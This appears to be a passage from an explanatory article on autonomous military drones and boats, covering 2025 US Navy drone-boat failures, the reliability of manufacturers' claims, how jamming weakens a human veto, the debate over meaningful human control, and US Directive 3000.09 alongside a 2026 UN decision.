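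Shield AI also says that operators kept "human-on-the-loop" authority throughout. That term usually means a person can veto an attack, but an operator who decides whether to engage is giving approval. The Pentagon official used a similar term for the Swarm Forge trials, in which a commander confirms the target. The label matters less than what the drone does if nobody responds, because a person has only a veto if the drone attacks by default.

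### The US Navy's drone boats

The US Navy wants swarms of autonomous boats, but its tests went wrong three times between May and July 2025. The first failure involved 30 boats running Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, and crews were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software.

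Idling is a sensible fallback for one boat that can't accept its orders. But when all the boats idled at once, they became a potential hazard to other vessels, much as Baidu's stationary robotaxis did in Wuhan.

Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the account of the second failure, on 23 June, from Manson's book *Project Maven*. A towboat was pulling an autonomous boat out of harbour when an operator on the dock accidentally sent a command that released the autonomous boat's safety lock. In autonomous mode, the boat had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat. It accelerated, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, putting a person in the water. It then turned back towards the towboat at speed. Another captain steered a boat into its path, and a third boat rescued the person. The incident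 lasted three minutes.

The towboat's captain could not take control of the autonomous boat. The only person known to have sent it a command was on the dock, and that command had caused the danger. The programme later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. An emergency stop that anyone towing a boat can reach would be another obvious precaution.

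In July, a boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Jeans cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed this collision and the June accident on software failures and human error. Communication had broken down between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, whose software had controlled the boat in the June accident. L3Harris defended its product and said the operator who made the mistake was not its employee.

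### How far to trust manufacturers' accounts

In an early explanation of the June accident, the Navy told DefenseScoop that the unmanned vessel had received an "inadvertent command", but it did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault was responsible (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). Much of what outsiders know about the three failures comes from journalists' sources, leaked videos and the sailors' report.

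Companies' accounts are useful for learning what they tried, but less reliable on how well it worked and who was in charge. In January 2026, one operator used Auterion's software to direct three drones carrying live explosives against three targets in Florida. Manson reports that the targets were inflatable tanks. One version of Auterion's announcement says that US troops "observed" the operation, while another, *Swarm Forge Program* (2026), says that they "conducted" it. Only the second version would be evidence that soldiers can use the system themselves.

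The reported numbers also need careful reading. John Biggs quotes Auterion as saying it has shown "swarms of 22 systems", while Manson describes two swarms of 11 drones flying at the same time. If these were the same event, no more than 11 drones acted as one group. Swarmer claims more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but that total does not show how many involved drones working together. Meier credits Auterion's technology with 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and a spokesperson for the Ukrainian armed forces was unable to comment.

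Advertising can also make a system sound more independent than it is. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Shield AI said its software would let LUCAS drones act "without human intervention" while one operator commanded the swarm. Both can be true if "without human intervention" refers only to flying. But after the Oklahoma trial, InternetUA ran a headline saying the operator was no longer needed, which contradicts Shield AI's account.

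MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026) called this kind of collaboration "ready to deploy today". Shield AI (2026) was more cautious after a later trial in Spain, saying the next phase, in Ukraine, would focus on repeatability and reliability. A buyer would want the results of that phase before calling the system ready.

Reuters found that some of Anduril's drones performed worse in tests and combat than the company's claims of battlefield readiness suggested. Anduril replied that these were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests. That may be true, but a buyer needs to know how many failures there were as well as how many tests. Readers can reasonably give more weight to admissions that embarrass the speaker, such as the Pentagon official's story about the pickups.

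### Why jamming weakens a veto

A jammer transmits radio noise that drowns out other signals. The supervisor's picture may freeze, and an order may arrive late or not at all. If the link is lost, a drone that has to wait for approval can't attack, but a drone that attacks unless someone stops it will go ahead because the supervisor can no longer veto the attack.

Enemies can use jammers to stop drones that depend on outside signals, so armed forces have a strong reason to choose drones that can finish a mission alone. Shield AI says its software already flies attack drones in Ukraine without satellite navigation or communications. Once such a drone is out of contact, people control it only through decisions they made beforehand.

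A relay aircraft can keep the link working for longer, as the V-BAT did in Oklahoma, but losing the relay could cut off every drone that depends on it. Lockheed Martin's *T-REX Demo* describes a defensive swarm that remained effective after two drones briefly lost contact. This resilience is valuable in a swarm that blocks attacks but riskier in one that carries them out.

Since no link is certain to survive, engineers have to decide what a drone may do without one:

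| Rule | What it depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on targets, set before launch | Correct recognition | The software may take a civilian pickup for a military one |
| An expiry time for the approval | A working clock | The scene may change before the time runs out |
| A bounded area | An accurate position | Jamming can disrupt navigation, and civilians can enter the area |
| Return or shutdown when contact is lost | A way home or a safe place to come down | An enemy can end the mission by jamming |

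The expiry time is the most dependable of these rules, because jamming the radio link doesn't stop a clock inside the drone. The difficult part is choosing how long the approval should last. Suppose a commander has checked that there are no civilians in an area or within 900 metres of it. A car travelling at 15 metres a second could arrive in one minute, and a person walking at 1.4 metres a second in about eleven. Near a road, the approval should therefore expire within a minute. In general:

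longest safe approval = cleared distance ÷ speed of the fastest possible arrival

If the drone takes five minutes to reach the area, the commander would have to clear 4.5 kilometres around it to rule out a car arriving in that time, which is rarely realistic near a town. A second approval shortly before the attack would solve the problem, but jamming is most likely to block it then.

Setting a boundary is a clear decision that a person can make in advance. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map drawn by a person. The boundary limits where the drone can make a mistake but doesn't help it identify who is inside.

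According to Defence Blog, a drone that can't receive orders may return home, continue its stored mission or miss updates. Returning is usually safest for civilians. A drone that shuts down may fall with its explosives still on board. A reasonable compromise is to let a drone that is out of contact finish an attack a person approved, until the approval expires, but not choose a new target.

### Meaningful human control

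Campaigners and diplomats often say they want "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013, but governments have not agreed on a definition. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a ban on machines that can take lives without human control, but people who share that aim still disagree about what a person must approve.

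Some people want a human to decide on each attack. Their best argument is that whether an attack is lawful depends on facts that can change within seconds, since a soldier may surrender or a family may walk past. A commander who approves a two-hour mission can't foresee this, and the pickups in the Swarm Forge trial show that software can't always be trusted to notice the difference.

Critics reply that an approval may involve very little judgment. If 22 drones each propose a target and the commander spends ten seconds on each, the last drone waits more than three and a half minutes for a decision. Under fire, the commander will be tempted to go faster. The commander may also see only what the drone's camera shows, much like the Waymo agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Supporters of individual approval can answer that a commander who lacks the time or information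 should refuse, and that missing some attacks is acceptable.

Others would let commanders approve a whole mission within limits. They argue that commanders think most carefully before launch, when they have maps, intelligence and legal advice. Armed forces already fire shells they can't call back, and a ship's crew under missile attack may have no time to approve each shot. Firm limits on place, time and type of target could control a swarm better than a series of hurried approvals.

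The comparison with a shell is imperfect, however. A gunner chooses where the shell will land, and it lands soon afterwards. A commander who sends drones to search for military trucks approves only a description of the target, and software later identifies what matches it. The limits on the search must therefore be narrow enough for the commander to foresee what the drones will hit.

Mission approval is easiest to justify when the targets are incoming missiles, which carry no people and leave little time to respond. It is much harder to justify when the targets are vehicles near a road. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar distinction in 2021, when it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting others by type of target, duration, area and scale.

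Even a rule requiring a decision on each attack needs a definition of "attack". In Maryland, the operator marked five points but pressed one button. That could count as one decision or five, and the difference would have mattered more if the drones had been heading for five vehicles.

### The US directive and the UN decision

The US rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

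Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that attack only targets selected by an operator are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles. Auterion's Maryland drones would probably be exempt because the operator had selected the tank.

Two of the directive's design rules matter when communications are jammed. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off the attack or ask for further instructions. And if an uncrewed weapon relies on an operator to select its targets, it must not start selecting its own when it loses contact. The second rule does not cover weapons the Pentagon has approved as fully autonomous, so these may continue to choose targets after losing contact, within their other limits.

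International rules are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing them. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Binding or not, the text will need to specify what a weapon must do when it loses contact. Otherwise, a government could comply by giving its operators a veto that fails as soon as an enemy jams the signal.
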